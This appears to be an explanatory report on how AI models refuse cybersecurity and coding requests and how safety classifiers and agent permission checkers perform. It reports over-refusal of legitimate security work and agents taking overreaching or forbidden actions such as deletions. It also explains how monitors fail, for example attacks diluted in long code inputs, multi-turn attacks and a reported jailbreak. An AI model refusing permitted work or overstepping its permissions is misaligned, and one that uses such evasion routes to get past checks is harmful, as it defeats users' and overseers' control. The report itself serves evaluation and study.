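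Models gave full help less often in a longer conversation. Yang and colleagues put the same questions through a prepared dialogue that moved from an explanation to a feasibility assessment to a limited demonstration, after which the user asked for another version. Full help on the benign questions fell from 199 to 180 of 200, and on the ambiguous ones from 144 to 99. The drop varied widely between models. Across all three kinds of question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 went from full help on 67 of 75 to 20, while GLM-5 went from 57 to 51.

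The cause is hard to identify here because two things changed at once. The conversation was longer, and the last message asked for another demonstration, while some of the original questions may have needed only an explanation. In a search of the answers, 57 of the 105 that turned from full help into refusal referred to the earlier conversation, compared with 14 of the 298 that stayed helpful, which hints that the history mattered. In another part of the study, invented earlier replies at the start of a conversation also changed how much the models helped with the same ambiguous question.

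GPT-5.6 Sol sorted most of the answers, although it was one of the eight models under test. Claude Sonnet 4.6, another of the eight, agreed with it on 60 of 64 answers, and after discussion, the experts confirmed all 200 labels they reviewed. The researchers asked each model most questions only once. When they repeated some of the direct questions, about 7% of the question-and-model pairs switched between full help and something less, so small differences between models mean little.

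### Why do the two studies disagree?

Models refused 12.2% of legitimate requests in the competition study, while 3R-Bench found that current models did not fully answer 0.5% of benign questions. The obvious explanation is that models improved between 2024 and 2026. Results from three Claude models fit this explanation, though each model faced different prompts. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 19.5% of the competition requests, Claude Sonnet 4 left 3.9% of the CyberSecEval prompts unanswered a year later, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused none of the 50 ambiguous questions. The simplest way to measure any improvement would be to run the competition requests on current models, but nobody appears to have published such a test.

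At least some of the gap comes from the choice of requests. Yang and colleagues kept a benign question only if three experts agreed that its purpose was clear, while Campbell and colleagues included whatever the students typed during an attack. Many competition requests would probably not have passed as benign in 3R-Bench. One of its high-risk questions comes from someone who wants to test the login limits of their own website, and the experts decided a model should refuse it. In the competition study, the same question from a student would have counted as legitimate work.

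Campbell and colleagues define legitimate work by who is asking, while 3R-Bench defines it by what the answer would make possible. A defender whose employer has authorised the work will see a refusal rate closer to the first measure, but a model that cannot verify the employer's permission can be fair only by the second.

The studies also count refusals differently. Campbell and colleagues meant to count vague advice as refusal, but their search phrases would catch it only if it came with an apology or a warning. 3R-Bench puts partial help in its own category. For its ambiguous questions, the rate is 2.3% counting refusals alone and 24.8%, twice the rate in the competition study, when partial help and provider blocks are included. The newer models therefore look much better than the old ones on the first measure and much worse on the second.

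Public questions may also be easier because the models have probably trained on many Security StackExchange questions and their answers, which have been online for years. A student's request about a server under attack at the time has no published answer.

### Do coding agents refuse more?

Ordinary programming seems to cause almost no refusals. *SkillShield* (2026) gave six models 731 routine software tasks with each of five existing security defences in place, and none of the models refused a task on safety grounds. The paper's own defence, which adds written security rules to a coding agent's instructions, did cause some refusals. Rules written in advance, which mostly named specific dangerous commands, led to refusals in about 0.1% of cases. Rules distilled from the agents' past failures were broader, and one set made a Qwen3 model refuse 16.3% of the routine tasks because harmless tasks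 shared some of the same warning signs.

Results for security work vary much more. *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?* (2026) recorded no lasting refusals in 400 runs of an authorised penetration test, in which an agent attacks a system to find its weaknesses. An earlier draft reported that Claude refused 42% of the time, but the researchers withdrew that figure after discovering they had counted failures of an overloaded service as refusals.

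*A New Framework for Cybersecurity Refusals in AI Agents* (Jones, Dziemian and colleagues, 2026) found the highest refusal rates. The researchers built 20 toy web servers, each with an obvious flaw, and asked agents to find it. The servers ran on the researchers' own machine, so no real system was at risk. But the researchers made each server appear under the web address of a real organisation in a sensitive field, such as government or healthcare. A tester might do the same to imitate a live site.

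| Model | Toy exercises refused |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100% |
| GPT-5.2 | 100% |
| GPT-5.1 Codex | 100% |
| Nova 2 Lite | 99% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 85% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 70% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 13% |
| Nemotron Super 120B | 3% |

Responses from Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2 noted that the address belonged to a real website and cited a US computer crime law. Nemotron's low refusal rate is not a reason to recommend it, because it solved hardly any of the exercises.

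These numbers don't measure the share of real penetration tests that agents refuse, because the exercise uses an unusual set-up. An agent that saw only the request would reasonably think somebody wanted to attack a hospital. But unlike a chat model that has only the question, an agent can look at the server before it decides, and Jones and colleagues want agents to do this. Looking would have shown that the servers in the exercise were toys, but on a real hospital website the agent still couldn't tell whether the hospital had hired the tester.

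## How do the cyber classifiers built into deployed models work, and how often do they err?

A classifier that Google DeepMind tested for its Gemini models, an activation probe, flagged 0.7% of ordinary coding prompts, 6.7% of harmless security requests and 11.5% of harmless conversations about security. It missed 8.6% of short requests for help with an attack. Kramár and colleagues published these figures with a detailed description of the classifier. Anthropic has published long lists of what its cyber classifiers should block, but its figures for the latest release count blocks without showing how many were mistakes.

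Kramár and colleagues studied classifiers on prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash, a 2025 model. Google drew on their findings when it added probes to the public Gemini service, but the published error rates are for the research versions. All the classifiers in the study judge only what the user sends, not the model's answer.

### How does a probe score a prompt?

A language model splits a prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a series of layers. Each layer computes a long list of numbers for every token. These numbers reflect the token's context, so "kill" in "kill the child process" can get a different list from "kill" in a threat. A probe reads the lists from one layer, in this case the one halfway through the model.

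The simplest design is a linear probe. It has one weight for each number in the list, multiplies each number by its weight and adds up the results to get a score for the token. If *x*ⱼ is the list for token *j* and *w* is the list of weights, the token's score is *w*·*x*ⱼ. A mean probe then averages the scores of all *n* tokens:

f = (w·x₁ + w·x₂ + … + w·xₙ) / n

Finally, the probe adds a constant, converts the result to a number between 0 and 1, and flags the prompt if that number is above a threshold.

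Training adjusts the weights and the constant so that attacks score high and harmless prompts score low, but it doesn't change Gemini itself. The training set was small, with a listed total of 3,175 examples, including 1,928 short attacks. The team trained each design 100 times from different random starting points and kept the version that did best on a separate validation set.

Kramár and colleagues put a probe's cost at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost of having a language model judge the prompt.

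### Why does averaging miss attacks in long inputs?

Programmers often give an assistant a whole codebase along with a short question. To imitate this, the team combined short requests with the contents of several public code repositories. The resulting harmless inputs averaged more than 900,000 tokens, close to Gemini's limit. The mean probe missed 13.69% of short attacks but 99.13% of attacks placed in long code inputs.

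For example, suppose a malicious request has 50 tokens that each score +10, and every token of ordinary code scores −0.1. In a prompt with 50 tokens of request and 450 tokens of code, the mean score is (500 − 45) / 500 = +0.91, which is clearly suspicious. In an input of 900,000 tokens, the same request gives a mean of about −0.0994, while the code alone would give −0.1, so no practical threshold could separate the two.

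An attention probe tries to solve this by giving some tokens more weight than others. It first passes each token's list through a small neural network to produce a new list *y*ⱼ. It then uses one learned list, *q*, to set the token's weight and another, *v*, to set its score.

f = Σ exp(q·yⱼ) × (v·yⱼ) / Σ exp(q·yⱼ)

(The probes in the study have several such pairs, called heads, and add up their results.)

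The attention probe still takes an average, so enough harmless code can outweigh the attack. If each of the 50 suspicious tokens gets 1,000 times the weight of an ordinary token, they make up 99% of the total weight in the 500-token prompt but only about 5% in the 900,000-token input. The probe missed 9.98% of short attacks and 87.88% of attacks in long inputs.

The design that the team selected for further tests slides a ten-token window along the input, takes a weighted average within each window, and uses the highest average as the final score. Code outside the highest-scoring window cannot lower that score. This probe missed only 3.03% of attacks in long inputs, even though all its training examples were short.

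Taking a maximum has the opposite weakness, because every extra window is another chance for a false alarm. If one harmless window in a million scored above the threshold, and windows were independent, the probe would flag about 59% of harmless inputs with 900,000 windows. The selected probe avoided most of this problem, flagging 1.23% of ordinary long inputs. Another design, which used the single highest-scoring token for each of 20 heads, flagged 82.14% of them.

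An attention probe trained on long inputs also worked, missing 1.34% of the long attacks, but training cost 22 times as much. The team also used AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites and tests programs, to try about 2,500 probe designs. Its final design missed 4.76% of the long attacks. It flagged fewer benign security requests than the selected probe (5.37%) but missed more multi-turn attacks (32.05%).

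### How often did the classifiers err?

The table compares three probes with two Gemini models used as prompted classifiers. The first four rows give false positive rates and the last three give false negative rates.

| Input | Selected probe | Attention probe | Mean probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary coding prompts | 0.7% | 0.3% | 1.05% | 0.3% | 0.2% |
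| Ordinary long code inputs | 1.23% | 0.0% | 0.5% | 0.7% | 0.2% |
| Benign security requests | 6.71% | 10.07% | 11.41% | 14.09% | 6.71% |
| Benign multi-turn security conversations | 11.48% | 3.28% | 8.20% | 19.67% | 13.11% |
| Short attacks | 8.58% | 9.98% | 13.69% | 8.58% | 16.01% |
| Multi-turn attacks | 26.25% | 35.91% | 63.32% | 13.51% | 20.85% |
| Attacks in long code inputs | 3.03% | 87.88% | 99.13% | 6.06% | 13.42% |

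The selected probe and Gemini 2.5 Flash missed the same share of short attacks, but the probe flagged less than half as many benign security requests as Flash did. Flash missed about half as many attacks that develop over several turns as the probe did. None of the classifiers was reliable against prompts rewritten to evade it.

The 0.7% rate on ordinary coding prompts is fairly reassuring about code itself, because the team set the probe's threshold using ordinary prompts unrelated to coding and then tested it only on coding prompts. The probe did much worse on harmless security requests than on harmless coding requests.

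The security figures come from small samples. Every rate in the table for benign security requests matches a whole number out of 149, and every rate for benign conversations matches a whole number out of 61, so the selected probe probably flagged 10 requests and 7 conversations, while Flash probably flagged 21 and 12. The rates for multi-turn attacks fit a total of 259, which together with the 61 benign conversations makes 320, the published number of multi-turn test conversations. With so few cases, the selected probe's actual false positive rate could be anywhere from about 4% to 12% on the requests and from about 6% to 22% on the conversations.

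How often a classifier flags legitimate users also depends on what they ask. Kramár and colleagues describe the benign requests as questions about past incidents, such as the 2017 breach of the credit agency Equifax, requests to review code for vulnerabilities, and questions from learners on security training sites. Most of these are well on the safe side of dual use. Their example of an attack is "How do I execute a SQL injection attack", which a student on a web security course might easily ask. (SQL injection is the database trick described earlier, in which a visitor types part of a command instead of a name.) The study would count flagging that student as a correct detection. A penetration tester whose requests resemble the attack examples should therefore expect to be stopped far more often than 6.71% of the time.

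### When does a larger model decide?

A cascade uses the probe for clear cases and a larger model for uncertain ones. It needs two thresholds, a lower one, τ₁, and a higher one, τ₂. If *f* is the probe's score, the rule is:

- *f* ≤ τ₁: pass the prompt
- τ₁ < *f* < τ₂: ask the larger model and use its verdict
- *f* ≥ τ₂: flag the prompt

Moving the thresholds apart sends more prompts to the larger model, which uses more compute. To set the thresholds, the team started with a system in which the larger model judged every prompt. They then gradually reassigned prompts to the probe, starting from the lowest and highest scores. At each step, they chose the end that added the least error per call avoided. Sometimes the error fell, because the probe was right about a prompt that the larger model got wrong.

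The best combination of the selected probe and Gemini 2.5 Flash had a lower overall error than either classifier alone. It sent about 8% of prompts to Flash, although an appendix gives the figure as about 3%. A cheaper setting still beat Flash alone at roughly one fiftieth of the cost. The uncertainty ranges overlap, so the saving is much better established than the gain in accuracy.

A cascade may help security users less than others. Harmless security requests resemble attacks, so many probably fall between the two thresholds and go to Flash, which flagged twice as many harmless security requests as the probe did. The study compares cascades by a single weighted error, so it does not show how their false alarms divide between security users and everyone else.

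Rewriting the larger model's instruction did not solve the problem either. The team wrote eight alternatives, some designed to correct particular mistakes, and compared them on ordinary prompts and short attacks. None beat the original on both kinds of error. Those that caught more attacks also flagged more harmless prompts.

### How do the threshold weights affect security users?

To set each probe's threshold, Kramár and colleagues used a formula that weighs missed attacks against false alarms. They multiplied each error rate by a weight, added the results, divided by the sum of the weights, and chose the threshold that gave the lowest total on the validation set. The weights were:

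- 50 for false alarms on ordinary traffic
- 5 for missed attacks
- 2 for false alarms on benign security requests and conversations

Suppose a lower threshold would catch another 8% of attacks but flag another 1% of ordinary prompts. Under the formula, the benefit is 8 × 5 = 40 and the harm is 1 × 50 = 50, so lowering the threshold is not worthwhile. If the extra false alarms affected only benign security requests, catching the same 8% would justify an increase of up to 20 percentage points in those false alarms, because 20 × 2 = 40. Kramár and colleagues explain that they wanted almost no false alarms on ordinary prompts but considered occasional ones on security requests acceptable.

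Benign security requests counted for even less than the weight of 2 suggests, because the validation set contained only ordinary prompts and short attacks, according to the paper's overview of its data. The weight therefore affected how the team scored the finished classifiers but not where it set the thresholds, so a threshold that flagged half of all benign security requests would have looked no worse during selection.

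An earlier version of the study gave missed attacks a weight of 1 instead of 5. The team raised it because too many attacks got through, and published both sets of results. For the selected design, they were:

| Error | Missed attacks weighted 1 | Missed attacks weighted 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary coding prompts flagged | 0.21% | 0.7% |
| Benign security requests flagged | 2.01% | 6.71% |
| Benign security conversations flagged | 1.64% | 11.48% |
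| Short attacks missed | 16.71% | 8.58% |
| Multi-turn attacks missed | 39.38% | 26.25% |
| Attacks in long code inputs missed | 9.96% | 3.03% |

The heavier weight halved the share of short attacks that the probe missed. The false positive rate rose by about half a percentage point on ordinary coding prompts, by almost 5 points on benign security requests (from 3 of 149 flagged to 10) and by almost 10 points on benign security conversations (from 1 of 61 flagged to 7). Some of the change may come from the training run, since the weights also influenced which of the 100 versions the team kept.

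For an individual, these rates add up over a day's work. Someone who sends 20 ordinary coding prompts has about a 13% chance of at least one false alarm at a rate of 0.7%. Someone who sends 20 benign security requests has about a 75% chance at 6.71%. (This assumes that the errors are independent. In reality, a person's requests resemble each other, so some people would meet many false alarms and others none.)

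The weights apply to rates, not individual users, so they do not mean that the team valued one programmer 25 times as much as one security analyst. A 1% false positive rate on ordinary traffic affects far more people than the same rate on security requests. If security requests make up less than one in 26 of the harmless requests that Gemini receives, the formula penalizes a false alarm on a security request more than one on an ordinary prompt. The formula can be a reasonable way to serve all users and still leave security users with the highest error rate. To lower that rate without missing more attacks, a provider would need a classifier that is better at distinguishing harmless security requests from attacks, because moving the threshold only trades one kind of error for the other.

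### What do Anthropic's classifiers block?

Anthropic has published more about its policy than about how its cyber classifiers work. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) describes them as smaller AI systems that check requests and the model's output. Anthropic's biology classifier follows a "constitution", a written set of rules on what to block and what to allow. In 2026, Anthropic rewrote these rules to describe harmless uses in more detail.

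For cybersecurity, Anthropic lists examples in each of its four categories and says what the classifiers on Fable 5 should do with them.

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Developing or debugging malware, ransomware, evading antivirus software, denial of service | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, exploit development, privilege escalation, persistence | Block until Anthropic can better limit access to legitimate users |
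| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding vulnerabilities that other tools can already find | Allow many requests but block a large fraction |
| Benign use | Debugging, patching, log analysis, incident response, malware reverse engineering | Allow |

Even the prohibited category includes some legitimate work. Anthropic acknowledges that defenders regularly evade detection tools and copy data out of a network, for instance to check whether an alarm goes off. It still blocks requests for help with these steps because real attacks so often involve them.

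Some closely related tasks are in different categories. Debugging malware is prohibited, while reverse engineering it is benign, although both may start with the same file and a question about what one function does. Anthropic's intentions also don't reliably predict what users will experience. Anthropic originally listed malware reverse engineering as work that Fable 5's classifiers are not meant to block, but in October it said its classifiers may interrupt malware analysis for users outside its access programme.

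The classifiers on other Claude models cover similar kinds of requests. According to Anthropic's *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude Opus and Sonnet*, they block prohibited requests and high-risk dual-use requests by default. Under the rules described there, approved professionals could have the block lifted for high-risk dual-use requests but not for prohibited ones.

### What happens to a flagged request?

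The Hacker News (2026) reported at Fable 5's release that when a classifier flags a request to it, Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead and the user gets a notice. In the Gemini cascade, by contrast, the second model judges the request.

Rerouting makes a false alarm less disruptive, because a programmer whose harmless debugging question sets off the classifier still gets an answer, though from a less capable model. It helps penetration testers less, because Opus 4.8 has its own cyber classifiers, which block exploitation by default. Rerouting probably most helps people whose requests fall within Fable's wide safety margin, the band of probably harmless requests that Anthropic blocks as a precaution, but outside Opus's narrower one.

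Rerouting also provides some indirect evidence of how much the classifiers catch. Fable 5 scored about the same as Opus 4.8 on cyber tests, which Anthropic attributes to classifiers that detect the tests and reroute them to Opus 4.8. Mythos 5, the same underlying model without these blocks, scored far higher than Opus 4.8 on tests of skills such as exploit development. The classifiers must therefore have caught a large share of the test tasks that Fable could have solved and Opus could not. But a classifier that rerouted every request would have produced the same result, so these scores don't measure false positives.

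### How have the blocks changed?

Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9, 2026. The company expected the wide safety margin to block many more harmless requests and accepted this to make the model's other abilities widely available. According to The Hacker News, the classifier covered offensive tasks in general, including reconnaissance (gathering information about a target) and lateral movement (spreading from one computer to others on the same network).

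The blocks soon became broader. Researchers at Amazon had found a way to get Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards. Anthropic trained a new classifier that stopped the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, but which also flagged harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. By Anthropic's own account, the technique had given access only to routine defensive work, and several less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities. Programmers with no interest in security thus got more false alarms in return for a fairly small reduction in risk. (Anthropic had a further reason to act, since the report had led the US government to impose export controls on the model.)

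Fable 5.1, released in September, reversed part of this by allowing every user to look for vulnerabilities in source code, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model. On Fable 5, Anthropic had tried to block searches for vulnerabilities that other widely available models could not find. That rule was hard to apply because whether a search broke it depended on what the search found and what competing models could do at the time. The new rule depends on the task, which a classifier can judge more easily.

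The system card also reports fewer false positives than Fable 5 had at launch, though the classifiers were still more likely to intervene than those on Opus 5. Anthropic kept a wide safety margin because the new model was better at cyberattacks. A more accurate classifier may not block less, because the provider can use the improvement to catch more attacks.

In November, Anthropic released Fable 5.2. Pogorelec (2026), in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, reports that Anthropic recorded about 55% fewer blocks with it than with Fable 5.1 in early testing across three of its products. Cyber blocks fell by about 60% and biology blocks by about 40%. The classifiers still block penetration testing and exploit generation, and Opus 4.8 still answers the cyber requests they flag.

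### Why is a count of blocks not an error rate?

A count of blocked requests doesn't separate correct blocks from mistaken ones and leaves out the harmful requests the classifier let through, so it gives neither the false positive rate nor the false negative rate.

The table shows an invented example with 1,000,000 requests, 600 of them harmful. In both new versions, there are 60% fewer total blocks than before.

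| Version | Harmful requests blocked | Legitimate requests blocked | Total blocks | False negative rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old classifier | 500 | 9,500 | 10,000 | 17% | 0.95% |
| New classifier, case A | 500 | 3,500 | 4,000 | 17% | 0.35% |
| New classifier, case B | 200 | 3,800 | 4,000 | 67% | 0.38% |

Case A is a clear improvement. In case B, the classifier misses four times as many harmful requests as before. Legitimate users and anyone who saw only the totals would hardly notice the difference between the two cases.

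Anthropic says that the safeguards on Fable 5.2 are as robust as those on Fable 5.1, which would suggest something like case A. A 60% fall is also large enough that false alarms very probably account for most of it, as long as harmful requests were a minority of the original blocks. But the percentage doesn't show how common blocks were before the fall. A fall from 10% of security requests to 4% would still leave a serious problem, while a fall from 0.5% to 0.2% would matter to few people.

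Block counts can also change while the classifier stays the same. If a provider allows something it used to block, blocks fall even though the classifier is no better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. Blocks also fall if security professionals move to a less restricted model or stop asking questions they expect the classifier to block. Comparing both versions of the classifier on the same requests would rule out these changes in user behavior as an explanation.

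It is also hard to say what counts as a mistake. Anthropic tells users that a block does not by itself mean they have broken its rules, and its documents use "false positive" in two ways. In its description of the safety margin, the term means a harmless prompt that the classifier blocks. In the Fable 5.1 system card, it means a use that the classifier "is not intended to block". Suppose a company has hired a tester to break into its own server, and the classifier blocks the tester's request for an exploit. The block is an error under the first definition because the request is legitimate, but not under the second, because Anthropic intends to block exploit development whoever asks. The tester could therefore be blocked as often as before, despite the fall in false positives that the system card reports.

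Counts of sessions have a similar problem. SecurityWeek reported that at least 95% of early Fable 5 sessions ran without any fallback to Opus 4.8. That is a low rate of interruption for most users, but the figure would still be true if one session in 50 involved security work and every one of those sessions triggered a fallback. It also covers blocks in other fields, such as biology, and counts a session with one block the same as a session with thirty. The figure is therefore compatible with complaints from many users, which Anthropic acknowledges, that the safeguards are too broad.

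Experts could estimate what share of blocks were mistakes by labelling a random sample of blocked requests. To estimate how many attacks got through, they would also have to label a sample of the requests that the classifier passed. That sample would need to be very large, because harmful requests are rare.

Outside tests can avoid some of this by using questions labelled by experts. In the Security StackExchange test by Yang and colleagues, the share of ambiguous questions that providers blocked ranged from none for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna to a fifth for GPT-5.6 Sol, so the rate can differ widely between models from the same company.

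The benign questions in that test give a better idea of OpenAI's false positives. Only one answer to them, across all the models, fell short of full help, so OpenAI's classifiers blocked at most one of the 75 benign questions put to its three models. That is a good result, but the questions were plainly harmless, and each was sent as a single message. Kramár and colleagues found more false alarms in harmless conversations than in single requests, both for the selected probe and for the two larger Gemini models.

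## How well do classifiers judge shell commands?

In Anthropic's own tests, the classifier that checks commands for its coding agent, Claude Code, blocked 0.4% of ordinary actions and missed 17% of actions that went beyond what the user wanted. Independent researchers who gave the agent vaguely worded tasks found much higher rates of both errors, largely because nothing in the requests showed what the user had permitted.

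### Why is a command different from a request?

A shell command is a line of text that the operating system carries out. When a coding agent issues a delete command, the files may be gone before anyone has read the command, whereas a chat answer about deleting files does nothing until somebody uses it.

Programmers often run `make clean && make` to delete the files left over from the last build and build the program again. The project lists the deletion steps under "clean" in a file called a Makefile, so the command itself does not show which files will be deleted. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes two project folders in which an agent proposes this command. In one, "clean" deletes only the `build` folder, which the computer can recreate, while in the other it deletes the source code and the project's version history.

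A classifier that reads only `make clean && make` is missing the directory and several other facts that matter. An account with access to a company's shared storage can delete far more than an account limited to one laptop. Built files are easy to replace unless they are the only copy of a released product. The user's request also matters, because someone who asked why the last build failed may still need the old files that a fresh build would delete.

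### What does auto mode check?

Claude Code originally asked users to approve commands and file changes. Users accepted 93% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, and over time many stopped paying close attention. In auto mode, a classifier decides instead. At launch, the classifier was Claude Sonnet 4.6 prompted with a written policy.

Many actions skip the classifier:

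- reading files, searching them and navigating code
- editing files inside the project folder, because programmers can review those changes through version control
- actions that the user has already allowed in the settings, unless the rule is broad enough to let almost any program run

The classifier judges everything else, including shell commands, web requests and changes to files outside the project. The Decoder's *Claude Code's new Auto Mode tries to balance safety and speed* reports that, by default, the classifier blocks mass deletions in cloud storage and changes to live systems but allows file operations in the working directory.

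The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's actions. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that the agent cannot argue for a bad action, and removes tool output because it may contain hostile text. But this can also remove evidence the classifier needs. If a user writes "cancel my job" and the agent cancels job abc123, the classifier's input doesn't show whether the agent looked up that ID or invented it.

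Anthropic has since restored some of the missing context. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), the classifier now receives the state of the repository before a command that could discard unsaved work. It also checks whether code is going to a public or a private destination, since an upload that is routine when the destination is private can be a leak when it is public.

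### Why does the second stage miss more?

The classifier works in two stages. The first gives a one-word verdict and has instructions to block when in doubt. Actions it passes run immediately. If it flags an action, the same model reviews it again, reasoning before it decides. Anthropic published these error rates in March 2026.

| Test set | Error | After stage one | After both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
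| 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic employees | Harmless actions blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real overreaching actions | Dangerous actions missed | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic data leaks | Dangerous actions missed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage can release an action that the first stage flagged, but it never looks at an action that the first stage passed. It can therefore only lower the false positive rate and only raise the miss rate. If *m* is the first stage's miss rate and *r* is the share of flagged dangerous actions that the second stage releases, the final miss rate is:

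m + (1 − m) × r

In the data-leak test, the first stage flagged 982 of 1,000 cases and missed 18. The second stage released 39 of the flagged cases, or 4%, which raised the misses to 57. The same calculation gives a release rate of about 11% for the overreaching actions. The second stage also released about 810 of the 850 harmless actions that the first had flagged, or 95%. Although it let more dangerous actions through, it therefore distinguished between dangerous and harmless actions much better than a simple change of threshold would have.

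The 17% is imprecise because it corresponds to nine misses in only 52 cases, which gives a 95% interval of about 9% to 30%. (The 6.6% does not match any whole number of cases out of 52, and Anthropic does not explain why.) The set is small because each case requires an agent to attempt something dangerous in a real session and somebody to notice, so overreaching actions that nobody noticed are missing.

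In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly judged that the user had agreed to it. For example, it may treat "Clean up the PR", a request to tidy a proposed code change, as permission for the agent to overwrite the project's shared history. Anthropic tried rewriting the classifier's instructions but found no fix that was worth its side effects.

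The 0.4% figure is also limited because it comes from Anthropic's own staff, and the company does not say whether the 10,000 calls include types that skip the classifier. If they do, the rate among the actions the classifier judges is higher.

Small false positive rates also add up over a session. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), an Anthropic article about customers, reports that about 10% of sessions at the software company Gusto included a denial, and presents this as evidence that the classifier is useful. But at a false positive rate of 0.4%, a session with 26 independent harmless actions would have a 10% chance of at least one false alarm, so the Gusto figure doesn't show whether the denials were correct. A false alarm usually does little harm, because the agent receives the reason and tries another way. After three denials in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code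 goes back to asking the user.

### Did the classifier do better than people?

In August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default on most of its paid plans, partly because of an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Each tester worked on a coding task in an environment built for the study. Partway through, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were in an evaluation but not what it measured. The researchers then gave the same commands to the classifier.

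The testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%), and the classifier blocked 937 (89%). Anthropic also published how many commands only one of them blocked, so we can calculate how many both blocked and how many neither blocked.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed |
|---|---|---|
| **Tester blocked** | 137 | 6 |
| **Tester allowed** | 800 | 110 |

Adding the testers as a second check would have raised the number of blocked commands only from 937 to 943. The testers also got worse as a session went on, blocking about 17% of the dangerous commands early on but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

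But the testers were not working in their own code and had nothing to lose if a command destroyed it. Programmers may pay more attention to their own projects, although real users approved 97% of prompts by then, which suggests that many approve without checking. The study also used only clearly dangerous commands and did not report how often the classifier or the testers blocked harmless ones. The result is good evidence that the classifier spots obvious danger better than an inattentive reviewer, but weak evidence of how it compares with careful reviewers or handles borderline commands.

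Anthropic's comparison of real sessions supports the same conclusion, but the evidence is weaker. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose the mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

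According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), auto mode was the starting mode on every plan by version 2.1.283. Its errors therefore affect many people who never chose it.

### How often does Codex auto-review err?

OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, has a similar feature called auto-review, but it reviews fewer actions. Codex normally works inside a sandbox, where it can edit certain files and run local commands without network access. According to OpenAI's documentation, auto-review judges an action only when Codex requests permission to go outside the sandbox. Under the default settings, auto-review may therefore never check a command that deletes something inside the permitted folder.

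Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, give an example based on OpenAI's internal use. Of 10,000 actions, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and 720 went to auto-review, which denied seven. That is about 1% of reviewed actions but 0.07% of all actions, so a denial rate is hard to interpret without its denominator. After four of the denials, Codex found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it asked the user.

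Auto-review blocked 0.9% of the requests that OpenAI staff had approved. This is the closest figure to a false positive rate, though some of those blocks may have been correct, since people also approve dangerous commands. Auto-review caught 90.3% of synthetic cases of overreach.

Those figures do not show that Codex's reviewer is better than Claude Code's, which missed 17% of overreaching actions. OpenAI used synthetic cases, Anthropic used real ones, and Anthropic's interval of 9% to 30% includes Codex's 9.7%.

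### What if the classifier checks only the task?

A classifier uses less compute if it checks only the user's task, before the agent starts, instead of the agent's commands. Llama Guard 3 was used this way in *SkillShield* and was one of the defences that caused no refusals on 731 routine tasks. The true refusal rate for similar tasks is therefore probably below about 0.5%.

Llama Guard 3's false positive rate is low partly because the filter lets many harmful tasks through. On a separate set of requests to run harmful code, agents succeeded 67.4% of the time without a defence and 42.7% of the time with Llama Guard 3.

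With the paper's own written rules, the highest refusal rate for any one model was 0.68%, or five tasks out of 731, as long as the rules named specific dangerous commands. (The 16.3% mentioned earlier came from broader rules.)

These rates apply to task descriptions, not shell commands. The models received each description once and did not have to finish the work. An agent might accept a task and then stop at a harmless command halfway through, and this test would not count that as a refusal.

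### What happens when permission is unclear?

A request such as "delete the old files for these tickets" doesn't specify whose files the agent may delete. For *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) built 128 tasks with similar gaps. The tasks involve cancelling computing jobs, restarting services, and deleting stored files or branches of code. For each task, a fixed list defines what the agent may change.

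Claude Code's auto mode let through 115 of 142 forbidden actions, or 81.0%. Of these misses, 51 were edits to project files, which skip the classifier. Such edits are usually easy to undo, but here the project files held the records of jobs and stored data, so editing them had the same effect as running a command. The classifier missed 70.3% of the forbidden actions it judged and blocked 31.9% of the permitted ones. Across all actions, the share of permitted actions blocked rose from 9.2% in low-risk settings to 34.8% in high-risk ones, while the miss rate fell only from 88.1% to 74.7%.

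Ji and colleagues warn against comparing these rates with Anthropic's 17%, because they designed the tasks to be ambiguous. The test is more useful for learning why the classifier fails than for estimating how often it fails in normal work.

In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), a different team from the one behind 3R-Bench, gave the same tasks to three coding agents. They then added a sentence to each request stating the limits, for example that the agent may delete only the user's files in a particular project, and had each checker judge the same actions again.

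| Checker | Forbidden actions missed | Permitted actions blocked | Missed, limits stated | Blocked, limits stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 54% (13 of 24) | 37% (19 of 52) | 8% | 2% |
| Codex | 93% (78 of 84) | 10% (12 of 116) | 20–26% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% (28 of 35) | 31% (15 of 49) | 20% | 2% |

(When the researchers repeated the test without the added sentence, the miss rates were 67%, 92% and 80%, so some of the verdicts vary from run to run.)

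With the original requests, Codex and Qwen Code blocked a slightly larger share of the permitted actions than of the forbidden ones. None of the three checkers showed a statistically significant ability to tell the two kinds of action apart. Each checker judged only its own agent's actions, so the table does not rank them.

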